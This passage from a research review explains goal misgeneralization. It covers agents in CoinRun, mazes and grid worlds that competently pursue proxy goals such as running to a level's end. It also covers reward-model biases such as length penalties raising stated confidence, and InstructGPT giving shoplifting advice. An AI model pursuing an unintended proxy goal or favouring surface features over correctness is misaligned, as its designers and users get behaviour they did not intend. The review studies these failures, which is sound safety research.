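This loss is lowest when m is zero. The two responses have the same quality, so training can reduce any gap between their rewards only by reducing the weight on other features that differ between them. The loss therefore works even on surface features that nobody has identified, as long as some tied pairs differ in them.

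*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the researchers' own summary, describes a test in which a small language model recommended hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better, but in the training data they correlated almost perfectly with irrelevant features such as the street number.

| Training data | Same correlation as in training | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
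|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differed little in irrelevant features | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differed greatly in irrelevant features | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models trained with ties had more data in total, but quantity was not the only cause, because the two kinds of tie led to different results. In a separate experiment with a small neural network, accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed near 25 percent as the number of ordinary comparisons grew from 2,000 to 128,000. When a quarter of the training data were ties, accuracy rose to about 70 percent once the training set was large enough.

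Tie training requires a judge to recognize when two responses are equally good, which is difficult when surface features also influence the judge. If people rate a correct answer and a persuasive wrong answer as equally good, training on that tie reduces the weight the reward model gives to correctness.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

A reward model that no longer favors length may still favor other surface features. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on a reward model's scores, with and without a penalty for length. The strongest penalty shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Training without the penalty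 left confidence and open-ended accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. One likely reason is that it discouraged the model from using extra words to express uncertainty.

Scores on a fixed set of responses aren't enough to determine whether removing a bias from a reward model worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing cases that differ only in the language model that will train on the reward. The reward model's test results on the fixed set are identical in every case, but after training, removing the bias has succeeded in one case, strengthened another bias in a second, and reduced the true reward by overcorrecting in a third.

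A survey of 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning found none that reported enough evidence to confirm success. It recommends training a model with the corrected reward, or using that reward to select responses, and then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the results. These measurements can still miss a shift to a feature that nobody measures.

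## Intended goals and proxy goals in reinforcement learning

An agent can learn an unintended goal even when every reward it receives in training is correct. In CoinRun, a video game built for testing agents, the agent has to get past obstacles and enemies in each level. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* gives the goal as collecting "the single coin that lies at the end of the level". An agent that heads for the end of a training level also gets the coin. Reaching the end is therefore a proxy goal, which earns the same reward as the intended goal in training but differs from it in other settings.

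In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) moved the coin to random places after training. Their agents still dodged the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system trained with correct feedback competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations.

### Lost competence and wrong rewards

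An agent can also do badly in a new environment because its skills stop working there. In slides about the CoinRun experiments, Langosco and colleagues give the example of an agent that fails when the image contrast changes. Such an agent may die or get stuck, but it doesn't use its skills to reach the wrong place.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from a wrongly specified reward, on which an agent can score well while doing something its designers did not want. In goal misgeneralization, the agent scores badly on the reward it trained on. CoinRun rewards the agent with 10 points for the coin and nothing else, so an agent that runs past the coin earns no points.

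This check requires knowing what the training feedback would have been in the new situation, which is not always possible. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) discusses InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. If nearly all its training questions were innocent, the data also fit the rule "give an informative answer", and the advice would be a case of goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told the people who compared answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback itself was at fault. Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is correct.

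### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of what a system did. One treats the system as an "agent" that pursues some reward function R. The other treats it as a "device", a fixed rule d that turns each observation into an action without aiming at anything. For a recorded trajectory τ, the two explanations give the probabilities

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R),

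p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d),

where η is the prior probability of each reward function or device. A system shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agent is higher than p_device on average.

The researchers tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of path. In the table, a lower number means the explanation fits better.

| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of "agent" |
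|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 7% |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The comparison distinguishes the wrong goal in the second row from the lost competence in the third, but the researchers scripted these paths, so the result does not show that the method works on trained networks. The 2018 work that introduced the comparison also tested it only in small grid worlds, according to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024). Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable as environments grow. For the video games, they instead proposed a goal that seemed to explain the agent's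 behavior.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in a way that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. A model is capable of a task in some setting if brief tuning, such as a new prompt or a little fine-tuning, would make it do the task well there. Its behavior is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behavior is consistent only with some other goal.

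The definitions can conflict. Suppose an agent cannot recognize a coin that isn't next to a wall, and runs skillfully to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization under the first definition, because the agent pursues a goal but earns little reward. Under the second, whether it counts depends on whether brief tuning would get the agent to collect the coin.

Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and it doesn't specify how much tuning counts as brief. Their account of goals is also incomplete. It requires a non-trivial task but doesn't say what makes a task trivial, and any behavior perfectly performs the task of producing exactly that behavior.

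Both definitions follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which justifies ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior. Neither definition requires the system to represent a goal internally.

### Randomizing the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 generated levels, varied enough that an agent could not succeed by memorizing a few sequences of moves. The agents behaved consistently across random seeds, unlike the transformers in the syntax experiments, which often learned different rules from the same data.

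An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it, so the researchers counted how many invisible coins an agent would collect by accident. Agents trained only with the coin at the end missed visible coins somewhat less often than this baseline predicted, so the coin may have had a slight influence on them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten seeds and found no clear sign of such an influence, since their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. The two research teams used different training algorithms and networks.

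The researchers then placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the study, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) used shares of 0, 2, 3, 6 and 11 percent. The later version went up to 20 percent. When 2 percent of the levels had a randomly placed coin, agents missed the coin and ran on to the end about a third as often as they did with none. Larger shares reduced this further.

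At 2 percent, agents still ran past some coins. Agents also died or got stuck, and in the 2021 experiments this happened more often as the share of randomized levels rose. One possible reason is that looking for a coin takes more skill than running to the right. The later version measured deaths and stuck agents on ordinary levels instead, so that the difficulty of finding a moved coin would not affect this measure of competence.

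Two percent is about 2,000 of the 100,000 levels, whereas some pretrained text classifiers needed only ten counterexamples to switch rules. An agent probably needs more, for two reasons. First, a randomly placed coin is a counterexample only if it lies where the agent would otherwise miss it. Second, a labeled counterexample gives the classifier the right answer, but an agent that runs past a coin just gets no reward. It has to reach the coin some other way before it can learn what earns a reward.

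Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin moved instead of how often it moved. When the coin appeared anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level during training, agents learned to collect it anywhere in a level. Common counterexamples from a narrow range of positions were therefore enough in this game, but they were not enough in a maze.

### Mazes

In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, a mouse earned its reward by reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained mice with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, and varied the size of the region. Performance in fully randomized mazes improved as the region grew, but the mice kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner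 no longer predicted the reward perfectly during training.

In a second maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the mouse could not rely on location to find it. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the mouse had to choose between color and shape. It chose the yellow gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. In the 2021 version, the agent trained on a yellow gem and also followed color, choosing a yellow star over a red gem. Later experiments examine why agents follow color over shape.

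The mouse's choice of the yellow gem is goal misgeneralization if the designer wanted it to seek lines, but a success if the designer wanted it to seek yellow things. The reward was correct under both intentions, and nothing in training favored one over the other.

### Keys, shields and trees

An agent can learn a proxy goal that earns no reward by itself. In another maze, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key that the agent had collected. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, and "collect all the keys, opening chests along the way" worked about as well as "collect the keys you need".

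The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because they offered more frequent signs of progress than chests.

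A proxy like this is harder to measure than whether an agent reached a corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a version with at most three reachable chests, where the researchers counted the keys the agent carried. Carrying more than three keys suggests that the agent gives them too much priority. The count also helps to rule out lost competence, because an agent that could no longer navigate a maze would not collect many keys.

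Shah and colleagues found a similar proxy in a grid world where agents earned reward for apples and lost it when monsters caught them. Shields gave no reward but protected agents from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters nearby, so concentrating on shields was a good strategy. When these agents were placed in 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

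An agent can also create the new situation itself. In another of their grid worlds, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer remained. While the agent was still clumsy, chopping faster always earned more, so its experience fit both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". Once it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably.

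### What the actor and the critic learned

The CoinRun agents had two parts, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. During training, the critic's estimates helped determine which actions the actor became more likely to take. Both parts used the same network to process the game image.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Closeness to the end was a reasonable way to predict reward in the training levels, where the coin was always next to the end wall.

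The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through. The actor had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value the wall. A developer who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have predicted its behavior wrongly, and correcting the critic might not be enough to correct the actor.

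### Following a misleading partner

Goal misgeneralization also appeared in an agent that nobody had designed to show it. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It earned reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one, and it could observe its past rewards. In some training episodes, an expert partner visited the spheres in the right order and left partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order afterward.

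Because the partner was never wrong in training, the agent's experience fit two rules: "visit the spheres in the correct order, using the partner as a guide" and "go where the partner goes, and repeat its route if it leaves". To distinguish these rules, Shah and colleagues replaced the expert partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the new partner and kept losing reward, doing far worse than an agent that acted at random.

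When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. Doing nothing or acting at random in this game usually earns a reward of 0 or 1, so the agent lost much more by competently following the wrong partner than it would have by doing either.

The intended response to the losses was to start exploring. The agent had the information it needed to do this, but its training had included no unreliable partners. Its training had also included a separate task of predicting the partner's position. That task did not reward following, but it may have made the position easy to extract from the network. The agent's designers proposed training it with a wider range of partners, which would supply the missing counterexamples.

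### A needless question

Shah and colleagues' other example involves no reward. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In each example, the computer asked for the values of two unknown variables and then gave the answer. The examples fit the rule "ask for every unknown value, then answer" but also fit "ask at least one question before answering".

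The researchers tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 random prompts for each number of unknowns. It generally asked the right number of questions when there were one or three unknowns, but it asked an unnecessary question when there were none. For example, given 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was, and after hearing that 6 was 6, it correctly answered 8.

The prompt opened with a description that resolved the ambiguity in the examples. According to this description, the computer could handle "zero or more unknown variables" and would give the answer once it knew all the values. Gopher followed the pattern in the examples instead. This is a weak example of a goal, though, since asking one question before every answer could just as well be a habit.

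### A goal or a habit

The same doubt applies to the CoinRun agent. "Move right" could describe an outcome the agent pursues or just an action it repeats. The permeable wall result is evidence against a goal of reaching the wall, but it fits both a habit of moving right and a goal of getting as far right as possible.

Psychologists face this problem with animals. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points out that the same action can come from a goal, a habit or both, so watching the action is rarely enough to tell which. In a standard experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food less desirable, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), rats with moderate training then press less, which suggests they were pressing to get food. Rats with extensive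 training tend to keep pressing. A second test changes what the action achieves. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes behavior as goal-directed if it changes when the outcome loses its value or when the action no longer leads to it.

Neuroscientists often associate habits with model-free reinforcement learning, which does not plan ahead using a model of the environment. The CoinRun and maze agents learned this way, so on that view they have only habits. Other researchers disagree and tie habits to repetition. Repetition alone would not explain why the mouse went to the upper right corner, because each new maze required a different series of turns. That makes the mouse a better candidate for having a goal than the CoinRun agent.

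The formal measures don't settle the matter either. Suppose a system on Langosco and colleagues' grid moves right along an empty row until it reaches the edge. In their set-up, a device observes only what kind of square is ahead. A quarter of all such devices move right when that square is empty, while only one of about 400 possible goal squares explains the whole path. The odds therefore favour the device explanation by about 100 to 1. If "reach the right-hand edge" were one of the possible goals and had half of the prior probability, the odds would favour the agent explanation by 2 to 1. The result depends on the prior, which the researchers found hard to choose.

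*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing. In the paper's example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that does so 80 percent of the time scores 0.19. By the same formula, a mouse that always goes right scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese but 0.69 for the goal of being on the right. The measure therefore rules out cheese as this mouse's goal, but it gives a simple habit of going right the maximum score for the goal of being on the right.

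A better test would use CoinRun levels in which an obstacle forces the agent to detour left before it can reach the right-hand end. An agent with a habit of moving right would stay pressed against the obstacle, while an agent with the goal of getting as far right as possible would go around it. Using several differently shaped detours would make it harder for an agent to pass with a single learned reaction.

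The agent could also fail this test because it never learned to travel left. As a control, the experimenters could briefly train a copy of the agent on a few leftward detours. If the copy quickly learned to handle new ones, the original probably had the skill but did not use it, unless the brief training taught the copy that skill.

The test in which the outcome loses its value is harder to run on the CoinRun agent, because the trained network doesn't observe its rewards. The partner-following agent does observe them, and it kept following even when following brought losses. Its behavior looks like a habit if the outcome is reward, but goal-directed if the outcome is staying with the partner, because the agent found its way around obstacles to keep up. An experimenter therefore has to specify the outcome before testing whether an agent pursues it.

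## What decides which goal an agent learns

The mouse that chose a yellow gem over a red line had trained only on yellow lines. Following color and following shape earned the same reward in training, so something else must have determined which one it learned. The cause could have been how easily the network could detect each feature, the random seed, earlier training or the mix of training levels. Researchers have since varied each of these in small mazes, where training hundreds of agents is practical.

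### What the network can see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined what the mouse could see in the original maze. The game draws an image 512 pixels wide and shrinks it to 64 before the network receives it, which can reduce an object to one to four pixels. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The mouse often had a visible gem and no visible line, so its preference for the gem is weak evidence that it favored color.

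They then built a simpler maze of five by five squares. It had no dead ends, so an agent never had to cross one object to reach the other, and the objects were large enough for their shapes to be visible. A training run took about 40 minutes of computing time instead of 40 hours, which let them train over 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

The first 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line and differed only in their random seeds. Most strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original maze. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line. The shapes were the same in both tests, so a simple preference for color over shape can't explain the change.

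The explanation lies in how the network receives color. An image arrives as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either of those channels. On a black background, the channel it relies on determines what it can see in the test:

| Channel the agent relies on | Red line and yellow gem | Green line and yellow gem |
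|---|---|---|
| Red | Sees both objects | Sees only the gem |
| Green | Sees only the gem | Sees both objects |

An agent that relies on the green channel can't see a red line, so it goes to the gem and appears to follow color. When the line is green, it looks to the same agent just like the line from training, so the agent may choose it and appear to follow shape.

If this explanation is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red line should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line. In 100 new agents trained on black backgrounds, the first preference accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the second. This supports the explanation well but leaves much of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about both shape and color.

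Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background and expected them all to generalize in the same way. The line was visible only in the red channel, where a yellow line looks identical. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, only about half pursued the line. The researchers could not explain this result.

### Chance between runs

Nothing in the training procedure strongly favored one channel over the other, and the random seed seems to have determined which one each agent preferred. On black backgrounds, roughly as many agents preferred a red line as preferred a green one, although many had no strong preference. Some agents that navigated well chose a green line over a yellow gem, while others that navigated equally well chose the gem.

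To look for rarer differences, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If one run in 512 produces such an agent, an experiment with ten seeds has about a 2 percent chance of including one.

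The researchers searched a large set of measurements for anything unusual, so it is not surprising that they found some unique agents. But each measurement used 1,000 test levels, so that agent's strong preference is unlikely to be noise.

The CoinRun agents, by contrast, behaved consistently across seeds. The seed probably matters most when two rules are about equally easy to learn, as they were here with the red and green channels. Similarly, in the experiments that set text features against each other, retraining sometimes changed which one the model followed when the two had nearly equal strengths.

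### Two goals in sequence

Developers often train a system on one objective and then on another. Brown and Young (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) tested how the first goal affects what an agent learns from the second. Their agents moved through 8×8 mazes to reach an object such as a red cross. Reaching it earned a reward of 1, and every other step carried a penalty of 0.1. The 12 possible objects combined three colors (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring).

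The researchers trained 12 agents on a single goal and 96 on two goals in succession, with 3 million steps for each goal. They trained another 190 agents with distractors, extra objects that had no effect on the reward. To test all 298 agents, they placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They used every pair of 24 objects, some of which had a color or shape that had never belonged to a goal. This made 276 test environments, and each agent had 100 attempts in each.

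The training reward did not specify which object an agent should choose from a new pair, so the agent's choices might have been erratic. To check this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores predicted the agent's choice, as feature strengths did for text classifiers. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict its choices in the rest. The scores predicted the preferred object in 89.7 percent of the held-out pairs, excluding near ties, so an agent's choices were mostly consistent with a single ranking. Because the scores are fitted to choices the agent has already made, they can't predict its preferences from its training.

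The rankings showed that early goals persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to value crosses, but it still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though neither feature had earned reward in the second stage.

The outcome differed when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. It could already find the new goal by its color, so it had less to gain from learning the shape. Gradient starvation has a similar effect within a single stage of training. Reversing the order of two goals could also change the final preferences considerably, but only when the goals shared a feature.

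An agent's training score can hide what it has learned. Performance usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. In some runs it barely dropped, because the agent already pursued a feature of the new goal. A developer watching only the reward might conclude that the agent had understood the new task, when it had learned little about what was new in it.

### Latent policy gradients

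Brown and Young also tried to predict preferences from an agent's training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

The method describes each object by a list φ with ten entries, one for each of the four colors and six shapes in the tests. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and zeros elsewhere. A second list, w, holds the ten numbers that change during the simulated training. The saliency matrix S, which is the same for every agent, determines how w translates into values for the features. The value of an object is

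v = φ · Sw,

which is the value of its color plus the value of its shape. If the object is alone in a maze, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is exp(v) / (1 + exp(v)).

To simulate training on a goal, the method repeatedly changes w in the direction that most increases

p + τh(p),

where p is the probability of reaching the goal and h(p) is its entropy, which is highest when p is one half. The entropy term keeps p from rising all the way to 1, since real agents are not perfect. The changes stop when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. Without distractors, every change is in the direction Sᵀφ, so the end point is

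w′ = w + ((1/τ − v) / |Sᵀφ|²) Sᵀφ.

The settings of w that give the goal a value of exactly 1/τ form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in ten dimensions. Training moves w to the nearest point on the hyperplane, a step called projection. A second goal has its own hyperplane, and the second stage of training projects w onto it from wherever the first stage ended. Projection makes the smallest change to w that gives the new goal its required value, so old values tend to persist.

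Suppose there are only two features, red and cross, with saliencies of 1 and 2 and no interaction between them. Let 1/τ be 1 and both entries of w start at 0. For a red cross, φ is (1, 1), Sᵀφ is (1, 2) and |Sᵀφ|² is 5, so training moves w to (0.2, 0.4). Multiplying by the saliencies gives red a value of 0.2 and cross a value of 0.8. Cross has four times the value of red because saliency affects both how much w changes and how w translates into value.

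Now add a training stage with a plain red object, whose shape the example ignores:

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Plain red object, then red cross | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then plain red object | 1 | 0.8 |

In the second row, the first stage gives red a value of 1. The red cross therefore starts the second stage with the required value, so that stage changes nothing and the agent never learns to value crosses. In the third row, the cross gets its value first and keeps it. With a real first goal such as a red diamond, the diamond shape would take some of the initial value, so red would only partly block learning about the cross.

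Psychologists have found the same effect in animals. If an animal has learned to expect food after a light, and the experimenter then starts playing a tone with the light, the animal learns little about the tone. Brown and Young drew on the Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard model of such learning.

With the full saliency matrix, training on one feature can also change the value of another. In the fitted model, training on a diamond raises the value of circles, and training on a cross lowers the value of rings.

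### Predictions for new training histories

Brown and Young fitted the model's 57 parameters to all the agents together. They then tested whether the model could predict the behavior of agents it had not been fitted to. The table gives the average KL divergence between predicted and observed outcomes, where lower is better.

| Model | Held-out training histories | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
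|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, with no effect of one feature on another | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The most impressive results are in the second column, where a model trained only on agents with one goal made useful predictions about agents with two. Using only the last stage of training made the predictions much worse, so the earlier training matters.

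The order of the stages mattered much less. On the data used for fitting, the full model predicted the preferred object for 87.7 percent of pairs, compared with 87.1 percent for the version that ignored order. Order changes preferences only when two goals share a feature, so it doesn't strongly affect many of the agents. Brown and Young say their model may not capture order effects fully.

These accuracies partly reflect how well the model predicted whether an agent would reach any object. When the researchers counted only the attempts that ended at one of the two objects, accuracy fell to 79.0 percent, or 78.6 percent without order. These figures are probably fairer to compare with the 89.7 percent from scores fitted to each agent's own choices. The training history therefore predicts an agent's preferences fairly well, but noticeably less well than testing the agent does.

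The study also trained only one agent, with one random seed, on each training history. It can estimate average effects, because many histories resemble one another, but it can't show how much a single result depended on the seed. The color-channel experiments suggest that the seed could matter a lot. All the agents had the same architecture, learned with the same algorithm and had at most two goals.

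### Why shape won this time

Shape usually influenced these agents more than color did, whereas the original mouse followed color. Convolutional networks, a common design for processing images, are known to favor shape when classifying objects, and Brown and Young attribute their result to this tendency. That can't be the whole explanation, because the mouse's network was convolutional too.

The visibility of the objects is a more likely explanation. Brown and Young gave their agents images of 128 by 128 pixels, in which each maze square took up 16 by 16 pixels, so a cross looked clearly different from a ring. In the original maze, each object was only one to four pixels and had almost no shape to learn. Color was also less helpful in the new mazes. Black goals matched the walls, and agents trained on them generalized by shape.

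The choice of test objects also matters. In the original test, the line changed from yellow to red, so it disappeared from the green channel. This put shape at a disadvantage for any agent that relied on green.

The preference for shape over color is also only an average. In the fitted model, the strength of each feature in driving generalization was 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for both plus and ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. Red and blue were stronger than diamond, and an agent trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red objects, while one trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses. A thin line might also be a weak shape. Changing only the size of the objects in the image would show how much of the difference comes from visibility.

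### Rare levels and average reward

A designer can't easily change which features are salient to a network, but can choose the levels it trains on. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* analyzes how that choice affects whether an agent learns a proxy goal.

Let V(π, θ) be the expected reward of policy π in level θ under the intended goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. For example, if the intended goal is to reach the cheese in a maze and the proxy is to go to the corner, levels with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy has a V(π, θ) more than an amount C below the maximum for that level. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment. The dangerous case is when α is near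 0 and β is near 1.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its average reward over the training levels, but in practice the agent only gets within some margin ε of the best average. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, ε is 0.02, and 1 percent of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 point of reward on each of those levels, which lowers its average by at most 0.01, so training could stop at this agent. If C is 0.5 and 90 percent of the levels after deployment are distinguishing, the same agent can fall more than 0.45 short of the best average.

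The first theorem states this generally. Whenever α is no larger than ε, some policy is good enough in training, optimal for the proxy after deployment and more than βC short of the best reward for the intended goal. The theorem does not show that training will find this policy. That depends on the agent's inductive bias, which the theorem leaves out.

### Minimizing the worst regret

The proposed alternative uses regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the policy gets:

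G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ).

An adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains to reduce that regret. If the agent ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, the adversary can increase the agent's regret by choosing levels with the cheese elsewhere. The adversary can therefore find counterexamples to the proxy goal of reaching the corner without anyone having to know that proxy beforehand.

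The second theorem guarantees that any policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best reward after deployment, whatever the mix of levels. If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level and so has no regret. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it loses at most ε on any mix of levels. A weaker version of the guarantee applies to agents that see only part of the level.

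Regret is a better objective for the adversary than low reward. An adversary that minimized reward could choose impossible levels, where the agent would learn nothing. An impossible level has zero regret, because no policy could have done better.

The guarantee holds only if the deployment levels come from the same set that the adversary can choose from and the reward is correct in rare levels as well as common ones. If the designer had not first decided whether a red line or a yellow gem earned a reward, the theorem would not have determined which one the mouse should pursue.

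Choosing among the available training levels can't help if none of them distinguishes the goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent may learn the wrong goal whenever two substantially different goals have the same optimal policies throughout training.

### Where regret-based training fell short

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares the two approaches in three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, most training levels had three keys and ten chests, while the distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests.

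Under ordinary training, which used a fixed mix of levels, agents went to the corner or collected too many keys unless about 10 percent of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish task, about 1 percent was enough. In CoinRun, by comparison, randomizing the coin in 2 percent of the levels removed most of the failures.

The simpler regret-based method repeatedly trained agents on a saved collection of levels with high estimated regret. The more advanced one, ACCEL, also created new levels by making small random changes to the saved ones. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods produced agents that pursued the cheese when only 1 percent of the original levels were distinguishing. ACCEL succeeded in all three tasks when as few as 0.001 percent were distinguishing, but only if the researchers supplied the exact best reward for every level.

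Designers rarely know the best possible reward for a level, so the practical version of the method used the highest reward the agent had ever achieved in it. This failed in the task with keys and chests because the agent seldom opened all three chests by chance in the distinguishing levels. The method therefore underestimated both the best reward and the regret in those levels, and the adversary passed over them. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

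The methods also worked poorly when distinguishing levels were extremely rare, since the adversary could not reuse a level it had never found. The random changes in the main experiments could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed changes that could do this, ACCEL prevented the agent from learning the proxy goal even when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels.

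Better estimates of regret would address part of the problem. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) also found that existing estimates miss difficult levels. Its replacement estimate, combined with a new way of generating levels, outperformed earlier methods, especially in larger environments. However, the paper measured general performance, and a level can be difficult without distinguishing the intended goal from a proxy.

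### Agents built on language models

Language models go through more stages of training than the maze agents, and there is good evidence that earlier stages affect later ones. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on opinion-survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answered differently. They first used supervised fine-tuning to give 11 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model different political leanings, then trained the copies further on different mixtures of answers.

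A second round of supervised fine-tuning could remove any initial leaning if the new answers were roughly balanced. Direct preference optimization on balanced answers left the models' leanings almost unchanged. In some training sequences that included GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, no mixture of answers could restore balance. GRPO samples several answers from the model and compares their rewards. If the model nearly always gives the same answer, the rewards hardly differ and the model has little to learn from. This may be why the leanings persisted, and it suggests that persistence depends on the training method as well as the order.

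*Value Drifts* (2025) similarly found that the values a model acquired in supervised fine-tuning usually persisted through preference training. In widely used data sets, the preferred and rejected responses expressed similar values, so the comparisons provided little training signal to change the model's values. Artificial data in which the responses' values differed more could override the earlier values.

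Ordinary tests may not reveal these effects of earlier training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models that matched in instruction-following, refusals and capability after supervised fine-tuning. Identical further training affected them differently because the late stages of their pretraining had differed. However, all three studies measured survey answers, expressed values or refusals, which don't show which goal an agent pursues over many steps.

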